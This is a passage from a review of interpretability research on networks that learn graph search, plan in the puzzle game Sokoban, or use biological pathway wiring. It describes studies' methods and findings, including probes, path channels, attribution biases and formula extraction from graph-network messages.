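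A prediction about network size better supports the spectral method. The line graph's matrix has one row per edge, and a graph with 10 nodes can have 45 edges, so Cohen and colleagues expected networks with fewer than 45 numbers per token to fail. Networks with 64 numbers per token learned the task, and one with 32 did not, except when no graph had more than 25 edges. But other methods that store information about every edge might also need that much space. The other evidence is correlational. Moving one edge's vector in the first layer and checking whether the path changes as predicted would be a stronger test.

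We can't tell why this network and the one for trees learned such different methods. The reason may be that a two-layer network has too few layers for a long climb, but the graphs, inputs and tasks also differed. Cohen and colleagues leave the effect of depth to future work.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles and had transformers predict only the next node on a path to the goal. Their interpretability method doesn't require guessing the algorithm beforehand. For a given input, they changed each attention weight in turn and kept those that affected the answer or another important weight. They then used activation patching to find which input tokens each remaining weight depended on. This produced a diagram of the computation for that input, which they could compare with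 possible algorithms.

They concluded that the network searches from every node simultaneously. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. In the ideal case, the distance covered doubles with each layer, from one edge to two, four and eight. A GNN that passes messages only between neighbours can't do this, because each round carries information just one edge further. Because the transformer has access to all tokens, it can use a faster algorithm, and investigators have more possible algorithms to consider.

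Whether the network learned to search depended heavily on its training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them had low accuracy on problems that required five steps. Saparov and colleagues therefore constructed graphs that covered all search depths equally and made simple heuristics useless. A six-layer network trained on these graphs was almost perfect. When the training problems had at most 12 steps, the network could solve problems with 13 or 14 steps but not longer ones.

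Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out intermediate steps solved the problem. Saparov and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone won't give transformers robust search. Their networks were small and trained from scratch on this one task, so the results are only weak evidence about large language models.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible explanation for some of these failures. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether any path connects two nodes in graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$. The diameter is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two nodes that are furthest apart. The transformer in effect computes powers of the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for each pair of adjacent nodes.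 The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is the number of walks of length $k$ between them.

With two layers, the limit is 9. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a crude rule based on how many neighbours each node has. In experiments, ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm when Ye and colleagues removed the graphs above the limit. This suggests that when an investigator finds only a heuristic, the cause may be the training data rather than the architecture.

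### Degrees, rings and distances

A transformer may also solve a problem using a method that no one would put in a textbook. *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026, ICML workshop) examines a transformer that receives one token for each node and each edge. It covers three tasks: counting a node's neighbours, deciding whether a node lies on a ring, and computing the distance between nodes.

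The network represented the number of neighbours in its early layers and used this number directly for the counting task. For rings, Shin and colleagues found that it used evidence that a node is *not* on a ring, such as having only one neighbour, rather than building a circuit for detecting cycles. A network that relied only on such clues would make mistakes on a node that links two separate rings, because the node has two neighbours but is on neither ring.

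On the distance task, the transformer worked in stages. Early layers collected local structure, a single head in the middle of the network used it, and later layers refined a value that resembled the distance. One version of the paper's abstract describes the middle head as copying adjacency, and another compares its behaviour to choosing a tree by breadth-first search. Copying adjacency is much simpler than searching, so it can be hard to determine what a head does even when patching shows that it matters.

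### Networks that remember the graph

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing, a method developed for language models, to five-layer transformers that found paths, found paths between labelled nodes, or picked out patterns such as triangles. Circuit tracing trains *transcoders*, extra networks that imitate a transformer's layers with units that are easier to interpret, and then estimates how much each unit and input token contributed to an output.

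In all three tasks, the networks gradually merged the tokens relevant to the answer. To find the path 4→5→7, one network combined the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7) before it predicted node 5. In the task with labelled nodes, most of this merging happened in the third layer. In path finding, it happened in later layers when the graphs had more edges. "Token merging" describes where information goes but not how the network chooses the right edges, so it is less complete than the account of backward chaining. The method also only estimates contributions, and Dai and colleagues did not test those estimates by changing activations.

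More surprisingly, Dai and colleagues also found that the networks memorised the large graph from which all the training examples for a task were taken. Given a single node, a network could output that node's neighbours. In one experiment with a 10-node graph, the network learned to find paths in the memorised graph before it learned to use the edges in its input. With 50 nodes, it sometimes produced paths whose edges existed in the large graph but not in its input.

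A GNN that receives no node names could not make this mistake, because it applies the same functions everywhere and cannot distinguish node 4 from node 40 by name. A transformer with a separate token for each name can learn facts about each one, so an investigator has to check whether it is using the graph it is given. The transformers studied by Brinkmann and by Cohen avoided the problem because they were trained on many different graphs with changing labels.

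### Following attention across a graph

El and colleagues tried to read the flow of information from attention weights alone. They averaged the weights over the heads in each layer and then multiplied the layers' matrices:

$$A_{\text{total}} = A_2 A_1$$

If node c's attention weight on node b is 0.6 in the second layer, and b's weight on a is 0.5 in the first, this route adds 0.3 to the total from a to c. El and colleagues call the result an *Attention Graph*. To compare it with the input graph, they kept only its strongest connections, enough to give both graphs about the same number of edges.

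The method was applied to seven datasets in which a network has to classify nodes, such as scientific papers linked by citations. When attention was unrestricted, the F1 score between the two graphs was below 4% on every dataset. With a bonus for nearby nodes, it was between 28% and 86%. On Cora, a set of 2,708 papers, the unrestricted networks scored between 0.13% and 0.38%. About 0.14% of all pairs of papers are linked, so connections picked at random would score about 0.14%.

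The mismatch is less surprising than it sounds, because the unrestricted network's update rule doesn't include the input graph. The network received the words in each paper but not the citations, so it could only have recovered the links by inferring them from the words. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a transformer does with a graph that it receives as text.

In the networks with the bonus, nodes attended mostly to themselves, while in those without it, nearly all nodes attended to the same few "reference nodes". El and colleagues suggest that the networks without the bonus classify nodes by comparing them with these reference nodes. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on the three datasets of university web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different classes. On Cora, the networks without the bonus reached only 69%, compared with 84% to 87% for those with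 it.

Attention weights show little about what information passes between nodes, and multiplying them across layers leaves out the nonlinear steps in between. *When Graph Tokens Sink*, a study of language models that receive graphs as special tokens, found that the graph tokens that stand out most inside the model aren't necessarily the ones whose information the model uses.

### How the two families compare

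The best explanations of transformers are as readable as those of GNNs, so a general architecture doesn't prevent a network from learning a readable algorithm. Backward chaining, for example, takes a few sentences to describe and passes a demanding causal test. The attention-based GNNs that diverged from Bellman-Ford haven't been given such a test.

Researchers had more to find in the transformers than in the shortest-path GNN. Brinkmann and colleagues found edges represented at the tokens for child nodes and partial paths at commas. Cohen and colleagues found edges at marker tokens, and Saparov and colleagues found sets of reachable nodes at the tokens for individual nodes. In the GNN, the wiring had already determined where each node's distance would be, and researchers knew from theory which algorithm to look for.

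These studies don't show how much extra work this is, because each used a different problem:

| Study | Network | Graphs | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GNN, 2 layers | Edges with lengths, up to 200 nodes | Distances within two steps |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Transformer, 6 layers | Trees of 16 nodes | Path from root to leaf |
| Cohen and colleagues | Transformer, 2 layers | Edges without lengths, up to 10 nodes | Shortest path |
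| Saparov and colleagues | Transformer, 6 layers | Directed, up to 41 nodes | Next node on a path |
| Dai and colleagues | Transformer, 5 layers | Pieces of one graph, up to 10 nodes | Path |

None of the four transformers had to add up edge lengths, which was half of what the GNN had to learn. The transformers were also unusually easy to study. For example, Saparov and colleagues gave each token and each position its own slot in the input vector to help with interpretation, whereas a typical transformer mixes token and position information.

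### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have analysed the internal computations of a GNN and a transformer that are similar in size and solve the same graph problem equally accurately. The experiment by El and colleagues is the closest, since their networks had the same width and differed only in their attention. But node classification has no reference algorithm, the networks' accuracies often differed, and El and colleagues didn't measure how hard each network was to explain.

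A direct comparison could test three networks on shortest-path problems with edge lengths: a GNN that takes minimums, a transformer with one token per node, and a transformer that reads a list of edges as text. The second network has no tokens for edges, so it would need to receive their lengths another way, such as through an adjustment to its attention scores. If the second network were as easy to explain as the GNN, the main obstacle to explaining the third would be its text input rather than its unrestricted attention.

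The format used to write a graph as tokens also affects what a transformer can compute. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) proves that transformers of limited depth can't always convert one format into another. Some formats also lose information. For instance, if the tokens describe random walks through the graph, no transformer of any size can always tell whether the graph can be drawn without crossing edges. A fair test would therefore need several formats.

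The main measure would be how often an investigator correctly predicts the effect of changing one node's provisional distance. The investigator knows where to make this change in the GNN, but in the transformer that reads text, they would first have to use a separate set of graphs to find the right tokens and layer. The number of places they had to try would also be a useful result.

The paths should be long enough to distinguish the likely algorithms. After four layers, Bellman-Ford has covered paths of up to four edges, while a network that merges paths could have covered paths of up to eight. A transformer that doesn't match Bellman-Ford might be merging paths correctly, so the investigator should score each network against the algorithm that best explains it.

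*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. Sun and Toneva have so far tried it on transformers. In this experiment, it could show whether the GNN and the transformers had learned the same algorithm, but not which was easier to understand.

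## What does a planning network built for grid puzzles reveal?

DRC(3,3), a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, learned a way of planning that nobody had specified, and researchers have since worked out a good part of it. Unlike with the shortest-path network, they didn't already know the algorithm from theory. They could tell from the wiring only which activations belonged to which square of the board. Finding out what the activations meant and how the network computed them took several studies over six years.

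### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and walls with four boxes and four targets. The network steers a figure, the *agent*, which can walk in four directions and push a box if the square beyond the box is free. The agent can't pull, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The network receives a small penalty for each move and a large reward for solving the level. Standard levels have 10×10 squares, including a border of walls.

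Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by trial and error, without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure. It has three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times before every move, so each move gets nine layers of computation. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number per square. A layer computes a square's new numbers mainly from the 3×3 patch around it, using the same weights for every square. This is like a round of message passing between neighbouring squares, except that the weights depend on the direction the message comes from. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, and a fully connected network turns the last layer's grids into a move.

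The design therefore builds in the board's grid structure but no method of planning. Guez and colleagues called its inductive biases "weak but common". After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. A recurrent network without grid-shaped memory solved 74%, and a value iteration network, whose wiring imitates a planning algorithm based on dynamic programming, solved 56%. The built-in algorithm helped more on a simpler navigation task that suits value iteration. The value iteration network was far ahead early in training, with 80% against 30%, but DRC(3,3) had overtaken it by the end, with 99% against 97%.

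### From behaviour to probes

Guez and colleagues inferred planning from the network's behaviour. It solved new levels, learned from fairly few examples, and did better when given extra thinking steps, in which researchers show it the opening position repeatedly before letting it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six thinking steps raised its success on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. A planner would be expected to improve this way, but so could a set of learned rules of thumb that took several steps to settle.

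Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan inside the network. They trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe had 160 weights and used only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer. These probes did much better than probes that used the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely helped them, although it helped the raw-board probes a great deal. So the network stored each square's part of the plan at that square.

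Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans on the board and saw routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. They compared this to bidirectional search, which explores from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, an unworkable short route appeared first and a longer, workable one replaced it.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers made 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. Half the levels tested the agent's route and half tested a box's. The researchers then added the probes' vectors to the network's activations. One vector marked squares on the short route as "never", and another pointed towards the long route. With these vectors added, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar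 size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

Those levels were handmade and simple. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a related intervention on ordinary hard levels, changing the plan only at the current square. It redirected a box 49.3% of the time and the agent 7.1% of the time. Many failures came from directions that would have left a box stuck, which the network tended to avoid whatever the researchers wrote into its activations. The researchers therefore also measured a best case, which counted as a success if any of the three other directions worked. The success rates were then 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

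The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, which loses reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a "stay put" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, the network used it in place of much of the circling. The decoded plan's F1 also rose faster during circles (0.96 points per step) than at comparable moments outside them (0.60). So the circles, which someone watching only the moves would probably take for a mistake, seem to give the network more time to compute.

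### Plans in single channels

A probe combines many channels, so it can show that a plan is present without showing how the network stores it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and found that many could be read without a probe. In what they call a *path channel*, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent there will move in that channel's direction.

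Suppose a box has to move down twice and then right twice:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | box, ↓ | | |
| **Row 2** | ↓ | | |
| **Row 3** | → | → | target |

Two channels together represent the route. The box-down channel is active at the first two squares of column 1, and the box-right channel is active at the first two squares of row 3.

The real network has several channels for each direction. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry paths: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 that mix directions. Another 8 hold the next move, and 8 mark objects such as targets. The researchers could not label the remaining 21. Some of the duplication is useful because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels cover roughly moves 10 to 50, so a long-term channel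 can store the second push until the first is over.

The labels are less tidy than this suggests. Some channels mark a move with a negative number, and many are shifted from the real board by a square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues also checked how well a weighted sum of visible objects and future moves could predict each channel. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels, 0.48 for the mixed ones and 0.40 for the ones without a label. They regard these numbers as lower bounds, since a weighted sum misses plans that the network considers and drops. Even so, the weighted sum predicted the mixed channels, labelled "combines several directions", only slightly better than the unlabelled ones.

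Two experiments indicate that the path channels play a causal role. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's stored value at every step and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. However, the test only removes memory carried from one move to the next. The 37 non-path channels include the next-move channels, which the network couldn't function without but computes afresh for every move.

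In the second experiment, they changed path channels directly to redirect a box or the agent:

| Redirected | Through path channels | Through probes, best case | Through probes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.3% | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| Agent | 53.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The best-case column is the fair comparison, because the newer test also accepted any alternative direction that worked. For boxes, the margins of error overlap (±2.1 and ±2.5 points) and the newer test seems to have used easier levels, so the channels are not clearly better than the probes. They are clearly better for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the agent's moves. Their 53.2% is probably an underestimate, because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

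### How a route grows

Knowing where the plan is stored made it possible to read the weights that build it. Let $R_{r,c}$ and $D_{r,c}$ be the activations of the box-right and box-down channels at row $r$ and column $c$. If we leave out the other two directions and the recurrent layers' gates, which regulate what each layer stores and passes on, the update of the box-right channel looks roughly like this:

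$$R'_{r,c} = f\big(\alpha\,(R_{r,c-1} + R_{r,c+1}) + \beta\,(D_{r-1,c} + D_{r,c+1}) - \gamma\, D_{r,c} + s_{r,c}\big)$$

Here $s_{r,c}$ is the contribution from the visible objects, $f$ bounds the result, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive weights. The box-down channel follows a corresponding rule.

A route starts from $s$. Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate a few squares near each box and target. In the example, box-down becomes active at the box, and box-right becomes active just left of the target.

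The terms with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ then lengthen the route, using weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan-extension kernels*. A box pushed right off one square arrives at the next and can continue right, so activity spreads forwards through $R_{r,c-1}$. Activity also spreads backwards through $R_{r,c+1}$, because a box that has to be pushed right off a square can reach that square by a push to the right from the one before. So box-down spreads forwards from row 1 to row 2, while box-right spreads backwards from column 2 to column 1. The $\beta$ terms handle corners by letting the downward push from row 2 support the push to the right in row 3, which joins the two halves of the route. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, a route tends to stay straight until something blocks it.

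Negative contributions at targets and walls stop box-right from also spreading onto the target square and beyond it. These contributions come from the same filters and from channels that mark fixed objects.

The extension weights also remove bad routes. Suppose there is a wall at row 1, column 3, and the network has begun a second route that goes right first. Box-right would get a negative value at the wall. The term $R_{r,c+1}$ would carry that value back to column 2 and then to the box, just as it carries positive values back from a target. In a larger level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a route grow back from the target, hit a wall and fade. Another route then grew from the last junction. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped routes from fading in 85.1% of cases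 for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

If there is no wall, the two routes are equally good, and box-down and box-right are both active at the box. The term $-\gamma D_{r,c}$ then makes them suppress each other, so whichever is slightly stronger quickly dominates. When the researchers deleted the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. Only the short-term channels suppress each other this way, so a long-term channel can store a later push in a different direction.

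The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so another set of weights copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up one square. The next-move channels pick out the move at the agent's current position and spread it over the whole board so the output layers can use it.

### Testing the explanation

This explanation implies that the network can choose a longer route over a shorter one. Every move reduces the reward, but nothing in the update measures a route's length, and short routes usually win only because they connect first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The longer one won because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. Someone who assumed that the network compares route lengths would have predicted the opposite.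 When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route, the shorter one won.

It also suggests why the network fails on boards much larger than those in training. The output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the researchers had already replaced them with a small probe, which let the rest of the network run on boards of any size. The network could then solve a certain level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40, because the activations faded along the route. Multiplying all the weights that update the layers' hidden state by a constant let it solve the 40×40 version without retraining. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. Scaling only the path channels' weights worked less well, so the result is stronger evidence that fading caused the failure than that the researchers' list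 of path channels is exactly right.

The main parts of the mechanism recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues applied an automatic labelling method to the original network and four others trained from different random starting points. They found 28 to 38 planning channels in each, and all five had extension kernels. Most of the networks showed the clear pattern of competition between directions. In the original network, that pattern was complete after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps and then only grew stronger, whereas the shortest-path circuit kept shrinking long after its network worked.

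The explanation still has gaps. The clean extension kernels are averages of many kernels, most of which don't match the ideal pattern exactly. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan. The studies also disagree on whether the network searches. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The 2025 study found that routes compete by the strength of their activation, which partly serves as a value. Its conclusion that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, depends on whether this competition counts as reasoning about a goal.

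### What depends on the architecture

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues repeated their probes and interventions on a ResNet, a convolutional network with no recurrence, which had 24 blocks, each with its own weights. Single-square probes again found the plan. Their accuracy rose until about the 10th block for boxes and the 16th for the agent, which suggests that the network works out the boxes' routes first and then the agent's. Interventions worked very well in the first block, even though probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary, and nobody has traced this network's weights as Taufeeque and colleagues did for DRC(3,3).

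Recurrence is therefore not necessary for a readable plan. But this ResNet never shrinks or pools its grids, so it too has a set of activations for every square of the board. We can't tell from this network whether the plan would be as easy to find without that layout. Recurrence probably does make the weights easier to study, because the recurrent network applies the same three layers repeatedly, whereas the ResNet could extend a route differently in each of its 24 blocks.

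In an appendix, Bush and colleagues studied the same architecture, a DRC(3,3) network, on Mini PacMan, where an agent moves through 13×13 mazes, eating food and avoiding ghosts. They first tried the probe for the agent's direction that had worked in Sokoban, and found little. After some experimenting, they found that probes reading one square at a time could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. To decode the direction of travel as well, the probes needed the surrounding squares. The decoded plans formed connected paths and grew step by step, but they changed more often than in Sokoban and seemed to end at a pill or an edible ghost, not at a fixed time. Bush and colleagues suspect that their labels only correlate with what the network actually represents, and they report no interventions for this game.

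A grid-shaped network on a grid-shaped game is therefore not enough to make the plan obvious. In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so each square can have one correct label for the rest of the level. Ghosts move on their own, so in a game with ghosts the correct labels can change. The Sokoban result seems to require both a game whose solution can be expressed as fixed labels on the squares and a network with a place to store those labels.

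The most useful comparison for this question would be with a network that doesn't have the board built in. No published study seems to have reverse-engineered a transformer that plays Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that one might learn a different algorithm. The recurrent network without grid-shaped memory that Guez and colleagues trained would also be useful, but it scored 74% and would have to play much better for a fair comparison. A transformer could receive one token per square, which would keep the layout while letting distant squares exchange information directly. It would then not need to extend a route one square at a time, and might merge longer sections instead, as one of the graph-searching transformers did with its sets of reachable nodes.

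## Are networks specialised for biology and physics easier to explain?

Networks built for science are often easier to label than to explain. Researchers labelled the Sokoban network's channels after training, by studying what the channels did, but in many biological networks every unit is named after a gene or biological process before training starts. The name shows where the unit's input comes from, but not what the unit does with it. Formulas extracted from graph networks are more convincing explanations, although researchers had to assume much of the physics to get them. In large weather and fluid models, researchers look for features that match known phenomena, and their success depends on how well defined those phenomena are.

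### Wiring copied from biology

A *pathway* is a group of genes whose products take part in the same process, such as repairing DNA. Databases such as Reactome list thousands of pathways and arrange them in a hierarchy, from narrow processes to broad ones. A *visible neural network*, the term preferred in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), copies this hierarchy into its wiring. Each unit stands for one entry in the database, and its value is

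$$h_j^{\ell+1} = f\Big(\sum_i M_{ji}\, W_{ji}\, h_i^{\ell} + b_j\Big)$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function and $M_{ji}$ is 1 if the database lists entry $i$ as part of entry $j$, and 0 otherwise. As the review *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (2025) explains, training can adjust a weight $W_{ji}$ only where such a link exists. All the other weights stay at zero.

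*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) presents DCell, a neural network that predicts how well a yeast cell grows after losing certain genes. Its wiring follows 2,526 parts and processes of the cell, each with its own group of neurons. To score a process, Ma and colleagues compared how well its neurons predict growth with how well the neurons of its subprocesses do. A high score means the process combines its inputs into something more informative. But this method is a kind of probe, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the network relies on those neurons.

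*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes P-NET, which uses the genetic changes in a prostate tumour to predict whether the cancer has spread. Its six layers contain units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. Each gene unit receives three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or has missing copies.

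The DeepLIFT method scores P-NET's units by comparing the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input and dividing the difference among the units of a layer. If the output rises by 0.6 and the layer has two active units, they might receive scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Like attribution patching, DeepLIFT estimates a unit's effect without removing the unit.

A gene unit's name is fairly reliable because the unit has information about only that gene, but a pathway unit's name is less reliable. Suppose the DNA repair unit receives input from genes A, B and C, and training sets gene A's weight to 2 and the others near 0. The unit's output then depends almost entirely on gene A, but someone reading its name would conclude that DNA repair as a whole matters. Training doesn't prevent this because P-NET's only labels are for the state of the cancer, whereas the concept-bottleneck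 networks described earlier have a label for every named property.

### Retraining and wiring bias

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data from different random starting points. The networks predicted about equally well, but many units had different scores from those in the published network. In each of the two highest layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. DTox, a similar network that predicts the toxicity of chemicals, was far less stable. Correlations between the scores of two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so in the worst case the ranking was almost reversed.

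Averaging over many runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove biases that all the runs share. To look for such biases, Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET artificial data in which every gene was altered in every patient with metastatic cancer and normal in everyone else. Every gene therefore predicted metastasis equally well. Some units still scored much higher than others, largely the same ones in every run, and these differences could only come from the network's wiring.

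They also trained P-NET on the real genetic data with shuffled labels. The network could no longer predict the labels of new patients, but its scores were again consistent between runs and about as large as those from the real labels. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48. Units that can receive signals from many others, directly or indirectly, tended to score higher. P-NET already adjusts its scores for the number of direct connections, but not for indirect ones.

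Their proposed correction uses the shuffled networks as a baseline. After putting both sets of scores on the same scale, they calculate

$$\Delta_j = \bar{s}_j^{\;\text{real}} - \bar{s}_j^{\;\text{shuffled}}$$

where each $\bar{s}_j$ is unit $j$'s average score over all the training runs. The gene for the androgen receptor, which has a well-known role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. So did MDM4, which Elmarakeby and colleagues had supported with laboratory experiments. TP53, a gene that takes part in many processes, fell below zero. That doesn't make TP53 irrelevant. A gene can be important and well connected at the same time, and in that case the correction may remove some of its real importance along with the bias.

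Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Before correction, the scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that they mostly reflected something other than the particular cancer. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. We would expect this drop if the correction removed a shared bias, but subtracting one imperfect estimate from another also adds noise, which would lower the correlations too.

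Few researchers had made such checks. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired networks. Researchers had trained only one of them repeatedly, and had compared the explanations of only one other with explanations obtained after shuffling the labels.

### Pathways chosen at random

If the biological wiring matters, replacing it with random wiring should make a network perform worse. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) replaced the biological links in 15 pathway-based networks with random ones, keeping the number of links per unit the same. They then compared the two versions over 20 splits of the data into training and test sets. The table shows four of the results. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

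| Network | Predicts | AUC, real pathways | AUC, random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Spread of prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PathGNN | Length of survival | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | 0.892 | 0.897 |

P-NET has a range of results because Caranzano and colleagues tested it in three ways, randomising the links between genes and pathways, the links among pathways, or both. None of the 15 networks did significantly better with real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones.

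In a randomised network, the unit called "DNA repair" receives input from an arbitrary set of genes, so its name is wrong. Since this network predicts as well as the original, good predictions are not evidence that the original's names are right. Elmarakeby and colleagues argued that P-NET's wiring made it more interpretable by greatly reducing the number of parameters. The randomised versions have just as few parameters, but their pathway units are not interpretable.

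For four of the networks, not including P-NET, Caranzano and colleagues also compared which inputs mattered most. Of the 100 highest-ranked features in DeepKEGG, 21 were known to be related to tumours when the network used real pathways, and 20 when it used random ones. For two other networks, the rankings from the real and random versions had correlations of 0.56 and 0.40. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that the real pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretability. But the correlations are hard to judge without knowing how well two training runs with the same real pathways would agree. The comparison also covers only the inputs, while the main attraction of these networks is the named units between the inputs and the output.

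The strongest evidence for P-NET comes from its own developers. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) randomly divided patients from real tumour data into two groups and made a chosen gene mutate more often in one group, so the right answer was known. Whenever P-NET distinguished the groups better than chance, it ranked the chosen gene first. It failed when mutations in the gene were very rare, at about one patient in 1,000, even if the difference between the groups was large.

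P-NET was less reliable for genes that matter only in combination. In a separate simulation with 10,000 samples, it recovered about 80% of such genes when they were the only signal, but about 60% when other genes gave a strong signal on their own. An informative gene can therefore get a low score because the network relied on genes with stronger individual signals.

Miller and colleagues then added inherited gene variants to the tumour data. The predictions didn't improve, but BRCA2, which earlier research had linked to metastatic prostate cancer, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes. With inherited variants alone, BRCA2 ranked first in one version of the data, although P-NET fit its training examples poorly. Their simulations are a reason to distrust that last result, because when the network performed near chance, all the scores were close to zero and the ranking was meaningless. BRCA2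 may well matter, but the evidence for that comes from the earlier research.

### Formulas from messages

A GNN trained on moving bodies offers a better starting point, because its messages can have a precise physical meaning. By Newton's second law, the acceleration of body $i$ is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. A GNN that predicts the acceleration has nearly the same structure:

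$$\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j \mathbf{F}_{ij} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \phi\Big(v_i,\ \sum_j \psi(v_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ contains the body's position, velocity, mass and any other properties. The message $\psi$ replaces the force $\mathbf{F}_{ij}$ from body $j$, and $\phi$ replaces the division by mass.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used this match to extract force laws from GNNs trained on simulated particles. They first had to limit the size of the messages. A message of 100 numbers could contain the positions of both bodies in a mixed-up form, leaving the rest of the calculation to the update function. When the messages were that large and unrestricted, the numbers that varied most had almost no linear relationship with the true forces.

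In a plane, a force has two components. If a message also has only two numbers, the sum of the messages has to contain everything the network needs to know about the total force. The simplest solution is for every message to be the force multiplied by the same matrix $A$, because then

$$\sum_j A\,\mathbf{F}_{ij} = A \sum_j \mathbf{F}_{ij}$$

and the update function can reverse $A$ at the end. For example, the first number in each message might be 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 0.8 times the vertical force. Cranmer and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear combination of the true force components to the messages. For most of the force laws they tried, the fit was close to perfect. A penalty on large messages often worked as well as a strict limit.

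The next step was *symbolic regression*, a search through formulas built from simple operations such as addition, multiplication and powers. It favours formulas that fit well and are short. For an inverse-square attraction, the search might return

$$\psi_1 = \frac{m_i\, m_j\,(0.6\,\Delta x + 0.8\,\Delta y)}{r^3}$$

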